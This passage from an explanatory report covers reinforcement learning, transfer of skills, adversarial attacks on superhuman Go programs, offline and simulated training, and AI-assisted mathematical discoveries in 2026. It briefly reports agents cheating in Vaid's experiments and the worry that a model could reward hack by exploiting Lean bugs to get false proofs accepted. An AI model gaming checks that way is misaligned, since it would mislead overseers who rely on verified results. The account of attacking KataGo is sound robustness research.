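The models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and most practised tasks with no practical use. Some of the findings should hold at any size because they follow from how the training works. For example, even the largest model learns nothing from comparing attempts that all earn the same reward, and training that discards failed attempts can't teach a model which steps are common in them.

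The specific numbers are much less likely to hold for large models. A large model may need far fewer than 100 worked examples to start combining two skills, because it has seen so many other skills combined. It also begins with more complete solutions, so amplification alone may improve it a lot on tasks that a small model would fail.

Real tasks also lack an agreed list of primitive skills. Finding the right substitution in an integral could count as one skill or as five, and a model's classification under Qu's scheme would change with the count. A program could check whether a step was new in the made-up language, but for an ordinary mathematical argument, someone would have to search an enormous training set for anything similar.

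Some early results come from more practical settings. A pilot study by He and colleagues, in which models had to use software tools, found preliminary signs that practising skills separately again transfers poorly to tasks that combine them. Park and colleagues found that a model trained to prove theorems tended towards proofs that split into parts of similar size, much as their Countdown models did better on balanced expressions.

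The experiments refute the general claim that reinforcement learning can only make existing solutions more common. It is still unknown how often training does more than this in the largest models, and it will be hard to find out while their training data stays secret.

The table lists the conditions that mattered in these experiments.

| What must be present | Experiment that shows it | What happened without it |
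|---|---|---|
| All the primitive skills | Cheng and colleagues, invented biographies; Yuan and colleagues, Countdown | Combining skills didn't carry over to the new task |
| Primitive steps seen in succession | Abdulsalam and colleagues, scattered shrinking steps | The network didn't reliably learn to merge rules |
| Some complete solutions during practice | Qu, operations on digits | Two of three models gained nothing |
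| Practice on combined tasks | Yuan and colleagues, string functions; He and colleagues, data structures | Models did well on single steps and badly on combinations |
| Practice at the edge of competence | Zhang, Neubig and Yue, four difficulty ranges | Pass@128 on longer problems hardly improved |
| Some exposure to the subject | Zhang, Neubig and Yue, two kinds of story | Skills didn't transfer at 0.1 percent exposure or less |
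| Learning from failures as well as successes | Abdulsalam and colleagues, rejection fine-tuning | Progress levelled off early, with many illegal shortcuts |
| A suitable method for each type of problem | Krishnamurthy and colleagues, forwards and backwards | Accuracy stalled at 50 to 60 percent |

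## Where learned skills carry over to new situations and where they fail

A model can get better at the tasks it practises without getting better at anything else. If a pupil practises long division, a test with new long-division problems shows how well the practice worked, but only a test with fractions shows whether the pupil learned anything more general. Many reported gains from reinforcement learning are on new problems of the kind the model practised, but the case for learning beyond training data depends on gains on other kinds of tasks.

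Suppose a model has practised writing programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a box. New tasks can differ from this one in several ways, listed below roughly from easy to hard.

- *New surface*: the problem is the same, but the wording or the numbers differ.
- *Greater length*: the ball bounces fifty times instead of five.
- *New combination*: the box moves and gravity pulls on the ball, while practice had only one or the other.
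- *New structure*: familiar operations fit together in an unfamiliar pattern, such as one moving box inside another.
- *New idea*: the solution needs a principle that practice never called for.

### A long plateau and a sudden jump

*RL Grokking Recipe* describes an experiment with this kind of bouncing-ball program. A model with 4 billion parameters practised on 6,000 fairly easy problems of six types, including rotating boxes, moving boxes and gravity. It earned a reward only if its program passed every test. The reward stayed near zero for most of the first 200 training steps, then jumped, and the model was soon solving about 70 percent of the practice problems.

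The number of successes in each training step helps explain this pattern. Each step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, most steps contain at most one success to reinforce, but if one in ten succeeds, a step contains about 77. Progress is therefore very slow at first and speeds up as successes become more common.

The plateau was longer for the programming puzzles that the starting model had failed in all 128 attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions achieved nothing, so the researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed. After about 100 steps of this, the model still fully solved less than 1 percent of the puzzles. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions, and the success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more steps before rising to nearly 100 percent. Stopping the run at step 400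 would have made it seem that the model couldn't learn the task.

Partial credit didn't help with a harder family of puzzles, where the model never found a complete solution. Practice on certain other puzzles could replace partial credit. The target puzzles required the model to find a sequence of colours, and practice on other pattern-matching puzzles prepared it well, but practice on equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not.

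### How far the new skills carried over

The researchers then tested the bouncing-ball model on problems unlike those it had practised. Before training, it had solved almost none of them.

| Test problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in practice | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | under 10% |
| Two practised features combined | 60–70% |
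| Unusual motion, such as a path that repeats exactly | near 0% |

New combinations were easier than problems two levels harder, so the list's order of difficulty is only approximate. The combinations were probably easier because a program can handle gravity in one part and a moving box in another, and the model only has to put the parts together. Combining skills mostly failed on the mathematics problems in *OMEGA*, where the solver had to work out how two methods interact.

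The failure on repeating paths is a little odd, because an exact simulator would handle them like any other path. The model's programs may have used approximations that were good enough for ordinary bounces. Either way, the model didn't learn to handle these cases by practicing on ordinary motion.

He and his colleagues found a similar pattern with data structures. Their models practised on sequences of 5 to 10 operations and were tested on sequences of up to 30. Models trained with reinforcement learning handled the longer sequences much better than models trained to imitate worked solutions, which did well at the practised lengths but dropped off sharply beyond them. A model trained on typical search trees and graphs also did better than before training on lopsided trees and graphs with few connections, though the improvement was smaller.

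The gains were small when a task needed a skill the model hadn't practised. In one test, a model trained on trees that sort single numbers was given trees that sort points on a plane, which requires splitting the points along one direction at a time. Training directly on the new trees helped far more, so the model could learn the skill but hadn't picked it up from the simpler task. Gains were also modest when the researchers disguised the original problem as a story about patients booking appointments. This changed more than the wording, because the model first had to recognise the formal problem behind the story, which it had never practised.

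One way to test whether models can handle new ideas in science is to use papers published after their training data ends. In *InquiTree*, Cui (2026) turned 30 neuroscience papers into a kind of game. An agent sees a paper's general question, then proposes something to investigate, designs a study and reads the result, repeating these steps until it is ready to draw conclusions. Of the five models tested, all but DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after their cutoff dates. Cui concluded that the models relied heavily on familiar knowledge.

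This is fairly weak evidence about discovery. Thirty papers split into two groups make a small sample, the cutoff dates are uncertain, and the models all date from 2025. The game also accepts a proposal only if it resembles something in the paper, so a good idea that isn't in the paper counts as a mistake. The game measures how well a model anticipates what scientists did, which is related to discovery but easier to score.

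### Gaps in superhuman skill

A game-playing program can be far stronger than any person and still blunder in positions that an amateur would handle. Its rating comes mostly from games between strong players, so how it plays in positions that strong players never reach hardly affects the rating.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues searched for such positions in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns through self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did. They trained an attacker to beat one fixed version of KataGo and let the attacker use KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves. This took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

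The attacker beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker is otherwise a poor player and loses to amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals.

The attacker won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that didn't search ahead. Its win rate fell slowly as KataGo searched more positions. The rate was 97 percent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is already enough for superhuman play, and 72 percent over 50 games when KataGo searched ten million, which can take over an hour per move.

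People can use the trick too. One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned it from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The player also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on the problem, amateurs can also win this way.

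KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original attacker completely. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against this defence and two others. In the second defence, the program and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently.

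| Program | Search per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, practice on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, practice on rings | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more practice on rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81 percent of games against the nine-round version when that program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. Even so, every defended program lost a large share of its games to some attacker, usually through a slightly different ring. To a person, these variations look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against. The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so later versions of KataGo may be harder to beat.

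### What self-play leaves out

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that rings are rare in self-play, so the network sees too few to learn them well. Rings also vary enormously in their size, the state of the stones inside them and much else. The network apparently doesn't carry over what it learns about ordinary groups of stones to rings.

Tseng and colleagues found an unrelated weakness that fits this explanation. An attacker won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network, which searched 512 positions per move, by getting it to give away two stones for nothing. The trick depends on a rule against repeating an earlier position. The network had the rule as an input but had learned to ignore it. The developer noted that the rule makes no difference in well over 99 percent of positions, and that changing it didn't change the network's predictions even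 in the positions where it matters.

Self-play therefore creates its own training distribution from the positions that copies of the program reach against each other. The program becomes extremely good at playing those positions, but a bad strategy that the copies have stopped trying can lead to positions outside the distribution, much as a small steering error takes an imitation-trained car to the edge of the road.

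Games that a computer can solve exactly allow a more direct test. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program to play Connect Four and checked its moves against a perfect solver. The program chose a best move 78.5 percent of the time in its own games, but in only 33 of 56 positions (59 percent) reached by random moves. The solver ranks faster wins higher, so some mismatches may be slower wins rather than blunders.

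They also tested Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a grid. On a 10-by-11 board, a version trained on a solver's answers made no mistakes in 60 of its own games but chose wrongly in 6 of 35 random positions. On a 9-by-10 board the pattern was reversed, with some mistakes in its own games and none in 34 random positions. The samples are small and the results mixed, but they show that a program can play its own games without mistakes and still choose wrongly in other positions.

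Training against more varied opponents can help agents' skills carry over to new ones. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares training methods for a card game with hidden cards. Two of the methods differed only in a setting that made agents keep playing against a fixed set of varied opponents as well as copies of themselves. Agents trained with this setting did better than those trained without it against all four outside opponents, which included two language models and a simple rule-based program. But they finished near the bottom when all the trained agents played each other, apparently because preparing for a wide range of opponents weakened them somewhat against other trained agents.

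### Learning from a fixed log

KataGo could practise the positions it played badly once somebody had found them, but a system that learns only from records of past actions can't do this. Hospitals, for instance, have extensive records of how doctors treated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but nobody would let a program experiment on these patients. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses this example to introduce *offline reinforcement learning*, which is reinforcement learning from a fixed log.

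The main danger is that untested actions look better than they are. Many methods learn a value Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in situation s. After an action that earned reward r and led to situation s′, they move this estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all possible next actions a′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

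Suppose ten doses of a drug are equally good, each with a true value of 5. The log contains many examples of two of them, so the estimates for those are accurate. The network must estimate the other eight without data, and it is typically off by about 2 in either direction. The highest of these eight estimates will be nearly 3 points too high on average. The program uses the highest estimate, so it favors a dose that nobody has tried. The inflated value then enters the estimates for every action that leads to this situation, and spreads from there to earlier ones.

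A program that can act corrects such mistakes by trying the dose and finding that it is not unusually good. Overestimates can even be useful to such a program, because they encourage exploration. A program that learns from a fixed log can't make this correction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that both kinds of learning can be unsafe, online learning because the agent explores and offline learning because it can't check its guesses.

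*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) compared two agents trained with the same algorithm and the same data on a simulated one-legged robot. One agent controlled the robot as it learned. The other never acted, and it did much worse in every trial. Training on a log of expert behaviour didn't help either, because the agent soon began to prefer actions the expert had never taken.

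*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) later reported that these bad choices almost always lie far from any data. The logged actions in several standard robot datasets averaged about 60 to 80 percent of the maximum strength, while the actions with the highest estimated values were almost always at the very edge of the allowed range.

*SMAC* (2026) lists three common remedies. The program can learn to choose actions close to those in the log, leave untested actions out of the maximum, or lower its estimates for actions it has no data on. The review *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a fourth, which is to estimate how uncertain each value is.

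A program that sticks to logged actions can still improve on the people who produced the log, because it can combine the best parts of different runs. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting without chance events, a method restricted in this way does at least as well as whoever produced the log. But the restriction also keeps the program from trying good actions that nobody has tried. This supports Silver and Sutton's emphasis on an agent's own experience, since an agent can't use a log of other people's actions to correct its mistaken ideas about what else might work.

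In robotics, a common compromise is to learn from logs first and then practise. The 2020 review describes a robot arm that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts and then improved considerably with further practice. In *Robo-ValueRL* (2026), robots trained in these two stages succeeded in 30 of 35 attempts at inserting a chip with millimetre precision, and in 58 of 70 attempts at taking blocks apart. The robots sometimes recovered from mistakes and moved more efficiently than the skilled people who had demonstrated the tasks. With only 35 attempts at inserting the chip, the true success rate for that task could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 94 percent.

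*ROVE* (2026) applies a related method to humanoid robots. It estimates how promising a situation is rather than the value of each possible action, so the program never has to evaluate an untested movement. This also lets the program learn from videos of people, whose movements a robot couldn't copy exactly, alongside the robot's own attempts and recordings of people stepping in to correct the robot.

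### From simulation to the physical world

Robots can also practise in a simulator, where falls do no damage and thousands of copies can train at once. But the skills they learn there may fail on a real machine, for example if the simulated floor has slightly more grip than the real one.

1. The robot tries many ways of walking in the simulator, and training reinforces whichever earns the most reward.
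2. Some of the best-scoring ways depend on the extra grip, for example by leaning far into turns.
3. On the real floor, the robot's foot slips a little.
4. The slip puts the robot in a posture it never practised, where its next movement is likely to be worse.

Training in an imperfect simulator has the same weakness as learning from a fixed log. The agent learns to favour actions whose value the simulator overestimates, and nothing in the simulator corrects the error.

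One remedy is to measure the real robot carefully and adjust the simulator to match. Another, called *domain randomisation*, is to vary the simulator at random. If friction, weight and motor strength differ in every practice run, the robot has to learn a way of walking that works across the whole range, which may include real-world conditions. However, the robot may become overly cautious, because a movement that works well at every level of friction is rarely the best one for any particular floor.

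In 2019, OpenAI used domain randomisation to train a robot hand, entirely in simulation, to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. A conventional program worked out which turns to make. The hand completed 60 percent of attempts that needed 15 turns, but only 20 percent of those that needed 26.

A third remedy uses recordings of the real robot to correct the simulator. *ASAP* (2025), a method from Carnegie Mellon University and NVIDIA, first trains a humanoid robot in simulation, then records how its real movements differ from the simulated ones. A second network learns to adjust the simulated robot's actions so that the simulation reproduces the recordings. After further training in the corrected simulator, the real robot followed the intended movements more closely than with randomisation alone. Somebody still has to collect recordings for each robot, and the corrections are reliable only for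 movements similar to the recorded ones.

### Learning after deployment

A fixed version of KataGo can lose to the ring trick a thousand times in a row, whereas a person learns to watch for it after a few losses. Most language models have the same limitation, because their weights stop changing once developers release them. Sutton, who told Sequoia Capital that "all learning is continual," finds this strange.

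Letting a network keep learning causes two separate problems. One is *catastrophic forgetting*, where new training overwrites old skills. If a model that can use German is then trained only on Italian, each update changes the weights in whatever way reduces errors in Italian. Many of the same weights also matter for German, but the new training includes no German text, so errors in German go uncorrected. The usual remedy is to mix old examples into the new training. AlphaProof, for example, was trained with human proofs in every batch. Another remedy is to limit changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

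The other problem is that a network can gradually lose its ability to learn. The best-known demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare and colleagues, 2024), which Sutton worked on. In it, a network trained on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy was 89 percent on an early task but only 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler linear model, even though the later tasks were no harder. Over time, many of the network's units had stopped responding to any input, so training could no longer use them.

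Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, tracks how useful each unit is and occasionally resets a tiny share of the least useful ones to small random values, as at the start of training. The network then always has some fresh units to learn with, and in the experiments it kept its ability to learn over thousands of tasks.

The published evidence doesn't support Sutton's claim to Sequoia Capital that the ideas behind this method make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The experiments mainly measured how well networks learned new tasks, not how well they remembered old ones. The method resets only unused units, but ordinary training can still overwrite the useful ones. The networks were also far smaller than today's language models.

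Sutton and Javed's deeper reason for continual learning is the big world hypothesis. An agent that can't store a good response to every situation does better to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in, even if the world as a whole never changes. Sutton, Koop and Silver found some support for this in 2007. In a small version of Go, a simple program that kept adjusting its evaluation during the game did better than one that had settled on a fixed evaluation, even though the rules never change.

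The main reply is that large language models already adapt without changing their weights, by using their *context*, the text they are currently reading. This is how talkie could write simple Python programs and GPT-5 could improve its chemical mixtures. An agent can also keep notes and look things up, and developers can retrain a model every few months on what it has encountered.

This makes the big world hypothesis a weaker objection to fixed weights than it first appears, but some of what an agent learns within a context is lost when that context ends. In Vaid's experiments, for example, cheating carried over to a new problem much less when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes. Less cheating is welcome, but useful lessons could be lost in the same way.

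Some skills also seem to need far more practice than a context can hold. The bouncing-ball model made about 150,000 attempts before its success rate jumped. If each attempt took a thousand tokens, the full record would be 150 million tokens long. A stronger model might learn the same skill from a handful of examples, since it would already know most of what the task requires. An agent with fixed weights therefore loses more the more often it meets tasks new enough to need that much practice.

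## What AI systems have found that people had not

By December 2026, AI systems had settled several problems that mathematicians and computer scientists had worked on for decades. Not all of these discoveries support the case for learning from experience, because a system can also discover something by searching for a long time with what it learned from human writing, or with an expert guiding it. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how much people helped and how the developer trained the system, but developers often keep their training methods secret.

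### New ideas in Go and chess

The origin of a discovery is easiest to trace in games. In the second game of their 2016 match, AlphaGo surprised Lee Sedol with its 37th move, which some professional commentators at first took for a mistake. The network AlphaGo used to predict human moves gave it a probability of about one in 10,000, so human games alone would have steered the program away from it. AlphaGo played it because its search rated the resulting positions highly, with the help of another network that had learned from self-play to estimate who was winning.

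AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so any chess knowledge it gained that people lack must have come from self-play. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AlphaZero had such knowledge and whether strong players could learn it.

1. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected.
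2. They kept patterns that mattered more in AlphaZero's own games than in human ones, as a sign that people might not know them.
3. They tried to teach each pattern to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and dropped those it couldn't learn from examples.
4. Four top grandmasters solved positions that illustrated the remaining ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new positions based on the same ideas.

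All four did better after studying the solutions. If each had been as likely to get worse as to improve, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain could have come from getting used to odd positions. The study is modest evidence that people can learn what AlphaZero found, but few studies have tested this.

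A much larger study, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program compared the player's chance of winning after the actual move with the chance after the program's own choice. If these were 48 and 52 percent, for example, the player's move was 4 percentage points worse. Shin and colleagues generated 58 billion hypothetical game patterns for these comparisons, about 10,000 per move.

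Shin and colleagues found that after superhuman programs arrived, professional players made significantly better decisions and played more moves not found in earlier records. These new moves became associated with better decisions, which suggests that players weren't just experimenting at random.

The timing fits the idea that AI encouraged players to explore. It also fits the simpler explanation that professionals copied moves from the strong programs soon available for practice, since a copied move counts as new the first time a person plays it. Either way, the players gained something from the programs that decades of human play had not given them.

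### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow, but irregularly. A standard formula, li(x), estimates how many there are up to x. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the formula gives about 78,628, so it is off by 130. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that this error always stays small. In a version that Lowell Schoenfeld worked out in 1976, it is less than

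√x · ln x / (8π)

for every x of at least 2,657. For a million, the limit is about 550.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts out as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to nearly all complex numbers s. It states that, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero of this function has a real part of exactly 1/2. Each of these zeros adds a wave to the count of primes, and its real part determines how fast the wave grows.

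On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, that is probably more than people have ever written in the language. There is no ordinary paper. The written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted by Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

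The proof passed its checks within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four of them. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in the Mathlib library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers accepted every step.

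As with AlphaProof, the formal statement could have been wrong even if every step of the proof was valid. Bill Gasarch raised this risk for AI proofs in general in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The risk is small here because people wrote and vetted the statement before the proof existed.

Another worry was that an AI system might reward hack by exploiting a bug in Lean to get a false proof accepted. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, though Breitner had not seen a model exploit one without being asked to. In response, Breitner wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. It was ready just in time for the Riemann proof.

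*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that on the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page human-written proof attempt by Alessandro Masullo, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Alpöge's proof is hundreds of times longer, but mathematicians could trust it sooner because software could check all of it.

Claude had expert help in finding the proof. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge recalls starting with an easier case and then steering Claude towards one that seemed to let two ideas be combined. Near the end, according to Alpöge, Claude made a suggestion that proved essential. Torres cites a Quanta report that this took months of repeated, expert-guided work. Anthropic has not disclosed how it trained the model, so nobody outside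 the company can tell how much of Claude's contribution came from practice on its own proofs.

Most of the material for the proof had already been published. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The proof therefore combined ideas in a way that nobody had managed in 167 years, and it needed no new observations.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

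People had a smaller role in refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT. Suppose a host is choosing which of n people to invite and has a list of rules such as "invite Ana, or invite Ben, or leave out Carl". Each rule has three parts, and at least one must hold. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any guest list satisfies all the rules.

Trying every list takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 people. The best earlier algorithms needed roughly 1.31ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.39n), which is about 500 billion for 100 people. Researchers had spent decades lowering the constant in the exponent to 0.39. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that this constant can't go below some number c greater than zero, so every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

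In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found algorithms with no such limit. Fortnow gives OpenAI's bound in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out a less important factor, the number of steps is at most

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n)),

where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) plays the role of c, and it approaches zero as n grows. Whatever value of c someone proposes, the algorithm eventually needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps.

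"Eventually" here means for enormous values of n. With logarithms to base 2 and C set to 1, the fraction is 0.75 for n = 2⁶⁴ and 0.5 for n = 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷), and it drops below the older algorithms' 0.39 only when n exceeds 2⁵⁰⁰. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out the real threshold from the details of OpenAI's paper. Even the better version of the paper's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the rules, in the guest-list example), far more than any computer could store.

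The refutation therefore won't help solve practical problems, but it matters a great deal for theory. Many results showed that some other problem is hard if the hypothesis is true, and they no longer give a reason to think those problems are hard. Fortnow cautions on Computational Complexity that the problems may still be hard. The new algorithm also brings no improvement for some well-known problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

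OpenAI's result comes with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, and Szeider confirmed that the proof formalizes the right statement. Anthropic's version also has a Lean proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, without human input, after writing 14 million tokens, roughly the length of a hundred novels. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

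The model appears to have drawn on distant fields, since the paper cites several works on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, alongside standard work on 3-SAT. Most complexity theorists had expected the hypothesis to be true, so the model couldn't have got the answer by repeating the consensus in its training text.

Anthropic has not said how it trained this model or whether the model's weights changed during the search. The 14 million tokens record a very long search, but the model's ability to search that well could come from pretraining, reinforcement learning or both. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained its model either.

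### Other problems, including the unsolved ones

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that settle 372 open problems, as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). One result is a way to multiply two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, down from the previous record of about n^2.37. Another is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

That conjecture concerns networks in which every point needs a colour, and each link has a rule that fixes the colour at one end once the other is known. If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by colouring one point and following the links. The conjecture is that, given enough colours, it is *NP-hard* (at least as hard as 3-SAT) to distinguish networks where some colouring satisfies, say, 99 percent of the rules from networks where no colouring satisfies even 1 percent. Many results about how well computers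 can approximate the best solution to a problem depend on the conjecture.

OpenAI's proof, which has a Lean version, seems to contain a new idea. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the proof's construction completely new. This is some of the best evidence against the view that language models can only recombine what they have read, although even a new construction is built from known parts.

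Fortnow noted on Computational Complexity that the model solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it was given, which implies that OpenAI tried more than 3,700. The published results are therefore the successes from a long list, and these may be the problems that happened to suit AI. Most of the solutions came from a single prompt, according to the Quanta report that Torres cites, so people guided those searches very little.

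This objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky points out that for decades people had named it in advance as the problem to watch. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035.

In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Mathematicians already knew that a four-dimensional space with the same overall shape as a sphere can be continuously deformed into one. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) credits this result to Michael Freedman in 1982. The conjecture held that the deformation can always be done smoothly, without creases. The model constructed "exotic" spheres for which this is impossible.

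The model found two proofs. One uses equations from physics that describe magnetic monopoles, and Lean has checked it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean's theorem covers one exotic sphere, while the six papers show that there are infinitely many. The other proof uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison defined with two colleagues a few years ago. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) describes this proof as following a programme that Morrison had helped to develop. People had therefore proposed one of the two approaches but had not completed the proof.

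Credit is even harder to divide for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing liquids always have smooth solutions. OpenAI announced a solution in September with a full Lean proof. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted hours earlier about progress he had made with Alpöge, which built on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution. The AI system seems to have solved the problem first, but people might have solved it without AI, perhaps not much later.

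Attacks in cryptography can be checked in a different way, by the people who designed the system. In July, Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures that quantum computers shouldn't be able to forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model worked with one researcher for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000.

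The attack roughly halves HAWK's strength in bits, according to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). For example, a key that once took 2¹²⁸ steps to break would now take about 2⁶⁴. That is still a very large number, and the attack put no existing system at risk because nobody had deployed HAWK. But its designers, who had every reason to look for a mistake in the attack, withdrew HAWK the next day, which is good evidence that the finding was both new and correct.

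### Discoveries with weaker checks

Outside mathematics and computing, it is harder to establish what an AI system has found. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reported that the new system's function was still unknown in early October.

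The novelty of the finding is also in dispute. Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude. Rodríguez Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought a more likely explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic has said it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

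The dispute is about who knew what and when, so a Lean proof would not have resolved it. A search of the published record can't rule out that someone has the same result but hasn't published it. An enzyme's function also has to be measured in a laboratory. The finding may well prove important, but it is much weaker evidence of discovery than the refutation of a well-known hypothesis.

Protein designs can be tested physically. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes proteins that OpenAI's general models designed using reasoning and code. This task usually requires specialised biology models. Laboratory tests found signs of binding for all five targets. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*.

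A success rate of 11 percent is high enough to be useful. If every design had the same independent chance, testing 20 of them would produce at least one that binds about 90 percent of the time. But binding to a target is only an early step towards a drug, and the result isn't due to the general models alone, because specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates.

For most paid work, people have to judge the results. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how often evaluators consider an AI agent's work on real freelance projects at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent and two other leading models were at about 21 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

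This is a large improvement in a year, but the index measures whether agents match one professional on each job, and a good animation or floor plan doesn't have to contain anything new. The same generation of models that can help settle the Riemann hypothesis still does unacceptable work on most ordinary freelance projects.

### Proof and understanding

Many mathematicians object to treating solved problems as the measure of success. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

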